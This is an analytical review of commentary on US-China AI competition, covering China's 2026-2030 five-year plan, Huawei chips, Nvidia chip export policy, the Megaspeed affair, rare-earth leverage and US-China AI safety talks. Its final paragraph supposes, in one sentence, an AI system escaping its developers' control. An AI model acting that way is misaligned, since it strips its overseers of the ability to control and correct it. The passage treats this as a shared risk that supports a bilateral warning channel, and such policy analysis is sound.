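In March 2026 China approved its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Hart, Costello and Wong draw lessons from it in the Atlantic Council's *Five takeaways for US policymakers about China’s new five-year development plan* (2026). They argue that Beijing wants to spread AI across the economy as fast as possible and has a "major blind spot" about the jobs AI may destroy. They also expect China to become the world's largest funder of research, and to use the money to replace foreign companies as the leading owners of new technology. In April they corrected the paper, which had presented their own summary phrase about a self-sufficient biotechnology sector as a quotation from the plan.

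EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, supports most of what the three authors say about AI. The plan calls for AI in factories, farming, schools, clinics and government offices. Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The translation contains little on employment beyond a survey of AI's effects, retraining and job support, so "blind spot" fairly describes the emphasis. The plan does direct robots with AI towards sectors with labour shortages or dangerous conditions, a point the three authors leave out.

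Their account of research spending is less accurate. They write that the plan calls on the Chinese government to raise its research spending by at least 7% a year. In the translation, the figure applies to research spending "across society", which includes companies, and the plan classes it as an expectation, not a binding target. It is also lower than the 9.1% growth the plan gives for 2025. The figure is therefore poor evidence that China will overtake the United States in public research funding, though it may still do so.

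The largest omission concerns chips. Hart, Costello and Wong mention semiconductors as a focus of the previous plan and write that the new one is "aiming higher", so a reader could wrongly conclude that chips had become less important. The new plan puts integrated circuits first among six technologies for which it promises "unconventional measures". It calls for better advanced manufacturing, chipmaking equipment, high-performance processors and high-density memory, a list that closely matches what BIS restricted between 2022 and 2024. A separate passage calls for high-performance AI chips and the software to run them.

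Triolo's reading is better on this point. He sees the plan as an attempt to build a whole system of processors, software, data and computing centres that foreign governments can't cut off, and he finds no single headline target for chips. Schaefer doubts that the state can do much more to speed up chip manufacturing, which she considers an engineering problem. She expects quicker results from sharing existing chips better, and the plan proposes a national computing network for that purpose.

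A plan shows a government's priorities but is poor evidence of what it will achieve. China fell far short of its earlier goal of meeting 70% of its chip demand by 2025. But it far exceeded its previous plan for solar power, as Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same forum.

### Huawei's chips and their customers

DeepSeek's experience shows that China is still far from self-reliance in chips. After DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware, Chinese authorities reportedly pressed it to use domestic chips for its next model. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, including former Hub fellow Ngor Luong, cite industry reports that Huawei's Ascend chips were unreliable and exchanged data slowly, and that Huawei's software toolkit caused further problems. Slow connections matter most in training, so a chip that is inadequate for training can still be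 useful for running a finished model.

The bulletin also repeats reports that DeepSeek relied on Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, for its V4 model. If the reports are true, Chinese chips had improved a good deal since R1's successor ran into trouble. But the bulletin came out on 2 April 2026, about three weeks before V4-Pro, so it can't confirm how DeepSeek trained the finished model.

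Beijing is also trying to guarantee customers for domestic suppliers. The five-year plan promises more government purchases of "independently innovated products" and supports official purchases of computing services. Such orders give Huawei revenue and users who find faults in its software, even while Nvidia's products are better. But Chinese AI companies have to spend engineering time on weaker tools. More orders also do not by themselves increase the number of advanced chips that Chinese factories can make, the constraint Dohmen reported in 2024.

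The commission's staff point out that this policy is inconsistent, because officials press companies to give up American chips but have not pressed them as hard to stop training on the outputs of American models. Chinese AI could thus become independent of foreign hardware while still relying on foreign models.

### Whose technology other countries adopt

The Hub produced four more memos, on the Global South, with the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. They focus on whose technology people use rather than who has the best model. The earliest is Engelke and Wong's *Toward a coherent framework for US-China tech competition in the Global South* (2024). Its clearest example is Huawei, whose equipment makes up about 70% of Africa's fourth-generation mobile networks. Newer networks build on older ones, so a country that bought from Huawei has less freedom to choose another supplier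 later.

*Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024) applies the idea to AI. Participants feared that a Chinese company could own the network and the data centre, then steer a country towards the company's own AI applications. Dohmen proposes six measures of who is ahead: investment, infrastructure, use of local data, partnership agreements, public opinion and price. The two memos that followed in 2026 cite individual deals and market shares but do not apply these measures, so they can't show who is ahead overall.

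The papers on Latin America and Africa are more useful on what buyers want. *A US tech agenda focused on Latin America* (Wong, Matchett and Engelke, 2026) reports that Colombian participants at a Bogotá workshop said they cared mainly about price and suitability. Some said they had gone to Chinese companies after American investors turned them down. China's BYD has 92% of Colombia's electric bus market, and the charging systems built around its buses make it hard for competitors to win the next contract. In Africa, the Chinese phone maker Transsion took 48% of the market in 2025, partly by offering longer battery life where electricity is unreliable. *Developing an Africa-focused tech agenda for the United States to outcompete China* (Tucker, Matchett and colleagues, 2026) also describes how Kenya resisted American pressure to drop Huawei and bought from both sides.

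On this view, a three-month lead in AI may matter little to a buyer who needs something cheap that works. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expects "good enough" Chinese AI to become the default in many countries. Chinese models may not always be cheaper, though. Willison found that K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Most of the evidence in the memos comes from phones, buses and mobile networks, and lock-in may work differently for AI models. Replacing a mobile network means buying new equipment, whereas a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can often switch to another model with modest changes to its software. Lock-in is more likely where the model's supplier also provides the cloud service, data storage and applications, as Dohmen's participants feared.

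## Commentary on chip sales, enforcement and AI talks since 2025

Commentary written within days of an event records what its author believed before the outcome was known, so readers can later check the author's judgement. It seldom contains new data and can date quickly. On 12 November 2026, the Atlantic Council published *What Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit means for Washington, Wall Street, and Beijing* (2026), a collection of expert views on the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. The Council published *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026) twelve days later.

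Much of this commentary comes from outside the Global China Hub. Jessie Yin, Maia Nikoladze and Lize de Kruijf, who wrote two of the November pieces, have worked in the Council's GeoEconomics Center. The Atlantic Council's page for the Hub shows only the ten latest items, so it doesn't cover everything Hub staff have said about chip sales since 2025. The staff's views are easier to find in longer papers, mainly Dohmen's 2024 workshop summaries and Hart, Costello and Wong's analysis of China's five-year plan. Both are relevant to whether chip sales are wise, though neither discusses a particular sale.

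### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell to China under the Biden-era controls. In April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head, and the White House then reportedly paused a plan to restrict the chip, according to Fortune (2025). Within days the government required a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it had meant to sell, and in May Huang called the controls "a failure", according to a later Fortune article (2025).

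In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences for the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes this as an attempt to return to the "sliding scale" policy from before October 2022. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the deal gave the government a reason to approve sales that improve Chinese AI. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said it made American security principles look negotiable "for the right fee", Fortune (2025) reported.

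Beijing did not welcome the offer. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Days earlier, China's competition regulator had announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Chinese and American negotiators met in Madrid the same day.

The administration went further on 8 December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the revenue. BIS wrote the change into its rules on 13 January 2026. Kozlowskyj (2026) explains in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences, but would now consider each application on its merits.

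The rule also caps exports to China at half of the sales to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates those American sales, including AMD's comparable MI325X, at a little under two million chips in a year, which would set the cap at about 890,000. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, according to Kozlowskyj, so the cap would leave over half of that demand unmet. It is less clear whether BIS can enforce the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the new licences are difficult to audit.

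### Whether to sell

In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), ITIF supports the sales, arguing that they would send Chinese customers' money to American companies instead of Chinese competitors, fund research into the next generation of chips, and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF opposes the 25% fee because, on $10 billion of sales, $2.5 billion would go to the government instead of to research or profits.

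The research argument looks weaker than it did in 2023, because the American chip industry's revenue and research spending rose under the controls. It is also unclear whether sales to China add to total sales. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports a concern that making chips for China would use manufacturing capacity needed for American customers. If factories are already full, a chip sold in China brings Nvidia little extra revenue and leaves one fewer for American data centres. If they have spare capacity, ITIF's argument is stronger. The cap limits how far supply can shift but doesn't remove the trade-off.

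China's dependence on American technology is harder to judge. DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips and the orders for H200s show that Chinese developers still have good reasons to want Nvidia's chips. But Beijing's September 2025 instruction shows that it will restrict purchases even when Washington permits the sale. Rhodium Group thinks the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, and Semafor wrote in December 2025 that few people expected American technology to become the standard in China. Three months after the H200 decision, Hart, Costello and Wong also expected Beijing to keep replacing foreign technology.

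*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes a debate among Chinese commentators over whether companies should buy H200s to speed up their AI work or wait for domestic chips. Beijing could do some of both by letting companies import H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and steering government contracts and everyday use towards domestic suppliers. China would then gain computing power while Huawei kept its customers, and this is the hardest objection for supporters of chip sales to answer.

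The case against sales rests mainly on that extra computing power. IAPS expects the H200s to significantly boost China's most advanced AI. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* quotes an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity if it exported no chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Rush Doshi, a former China official at the National Security Council, called the decision "possibly decisive in the AI race" because China already has the engineers and the electricity. Participants in Dohmen's 2024 workshop also saw chips as a limit on Chinese AI.

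Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute takes nearly the opposite view in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, arguing that withholding individual chips matters less than it did and that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment will decide the next phase. This may be right about the United States, where power can be the constraint, but it fits China less well. If Doshi is correct that China has plenty of electricity, its constraint is chips.

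Opponents of sales often say both that H200s will greatly strengthen Chinese AI and that Beijing will refuse to depend on them. Supporters can fairly reply that these claims can't both be fully true, because chips that Beijing turns away add no computing power. Still, there is better evidence that sales add computing power than that they create lasting dependence. How much they add depends on how many chips are delivered, and the 890,000 figure is an upper limit.

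### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them. It can rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology called such remote access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot buy restricted chips, and noted that Congress was considering a bill to bring some of it under export controls.

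The administration acted first, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 that bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of AI chips they may not buy. The rule also requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it restores Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from getting TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips for them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, describes these measures in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) and calls the rule "a positive step".

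Renting chips overseas probably matters more to China than smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On those figures, a rule that stopped half of the rentals would deprive China of about twice as much computing power as one that stopped all of the smuggling. But a rule on rentals would require data-centre owners to find out who their customers really are, and a company could try to stay below the limit by renting through several intermediaries.

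### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was already under suspicion a year before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* described it as Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia and reported concerns that restricted chips were ending up in China. The matter became a political crisis in November 2026. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, that Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive and alleged Chinese spy. Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the American investigation. The company says Alice Huang left in 2025 and has no current role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed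 Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

Whether export controls applied to Megaspeed depends on whether it was really a Singaporean company. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its ban on AI chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that about three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a new holding company in Singapore. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet it won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Because it was Singaporean on paper, suppliers shipped the chips without a licence.

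Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suspects one of those customers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the entity list. American controls do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time. Senators were not told how many chips Megaspeed had received, so the number that reached China, if any, is still unknown.

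The government's conduct is also in dispute. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary, in late summer 2025 to ask about BIS's role in the case. After the call, BIS staff reportedly had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler. The order of events does not prove that Nvidia caused the restriction, and the Justice Department also later asked BIS to pause its case.

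In *Beyond the spy scandal*, Nikoladze and de Kruijf (2026) responded on 12 November that Washington must help the private sector protect technology and sensitive information from foreign threats, which treats companies as targets that need support. McGuire is more suspicious of them. He sees at least "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and takes it as a warning against leaving enforcement to companies that profit from the sales. Both views can be right, since a company may need better intelligence about its customers and still have a reason not to examine them closely.

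*Huang is back at Nvidia*, from 24 November, predicts in its full title that the fight over who controls chip exports "is just beginning", and cites calls in Congress for a crackdown. The prediction has held up so far, but only eleven days have passed. McGuire expects Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. One would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. Mark and Roberts wanted Washington to negotiate this kind of equipment restriction with its allies first.

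In another case, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips, BISI reports. If the allegations in such cases are true, BIS has trouble enforcing even the older rules, and the November rule gives it much more to check.

### Rare earths as Beijing's leverage

In an article of 17 November in the Atlantic Council's Econographics series, Yin argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls could lead Beijing to retaliate by restricting rare earths again, and that the trade truce had never dealt with this weakness in American supply chains. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and other products, and China has 91% of the world's capacity to refine them, according to S&P Global's *Trump-Xi summit to tackle China's rare earth dominance* (2026). Earlier Chinese restrictions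 forced car plants in the United States and Europe to close temporarily.

Recent events support her view. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for Biden's chip controls. In October 2025 it announced its strictest rare earth controls yet, which covered products with even traces of Chinese material (Baskaran, 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping make Washington back down in that year's trade war. Beijing then suspended both sets of measures under a truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea.

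China did not retaliate at once in November 2026. Its Commerce Ministry said the new chip rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, three days before the suspension was due to expire. The Straits Times suggests that China held back because Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027, Trump had just lobbied for Huang's return, and Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

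The extension suggests that Beijing would rather keep the threat than use it. It does not prove Yin wrong, since she wrote only that the American measures "could" bring new restrictions. The suspensions now expire together on 10 January 2027, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further. The MATCH Act could be such a measure. Teer (2026), in *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon*, counts at least nine materials that China brought under export controls between 2023 and 2026, so new rare earth mines alone would not remove the problem.

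### Talks on AI risk

The Hub papers discussed so far treat AI mainly as a contest and contain little on what the two governments might agree on. The Council's recent articles on that subject came from outside the Hub. *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), published on 14 September 2026 in the column of the Council's president, Frederick Kempe, urged the two leaders to put the threat from frontier AI at the top of their agenda. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) came out the same day. Its full title adds "Don't count them out either", and according to its summary, fear of catastrophic risks had already put AI at the top of the agenda.

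Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May, when the main concern beforehand was critical minerals. That meeting appears to have achieved little on AI, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) shows that the channel came only in September. The White House also said in September that the two men had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The September articles were therefore fairly accurate about the mood, since the leaders discussed AI risk and set up a way to talk but did not agree to slow anything down.

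The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States issued its remote access rule. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) describes Xi's appeal beforehand. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

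The clearest commitment concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds has taken part in the decision. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

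Neither government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that six countries and ten companies had made ten days earlier. The Next Web reported that the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Since neither government signed a declaration with so few requirements, both are unlikely to accept strict international rules soon. This does not rule out a direct deal between them, since each may prefer to negotiate without third countries.

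Rivalry makes such a deal difficult. To check a limit on training advanced models, each side would need to know how many AI chips the other has and where they are. American export controls give China a strong reason to hide that information, especially about chips it rented or smuggled. And if Washington aims for the largest possible lead, Beijing will suspect that any proposed limit is meant to keep China behind.

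Those who think agreement is possible can argue that an American lead would help, because a country well ahead can slow down without being overtaken and the country behind gains from limits that also bind the leader. But a lead of a few months leaves little room to slow down, and tighter controls to widen it would add to Chinese suspicion. Another argument rests on shared danger and applies whether or not either country leads. If an AI system could escape its developers' control or help terrorists, both countries would want to know early. A channel for such warnings requires neither side to slow its research or count its chips, so rivalry is a smaller obstacle to it than to limits on development.
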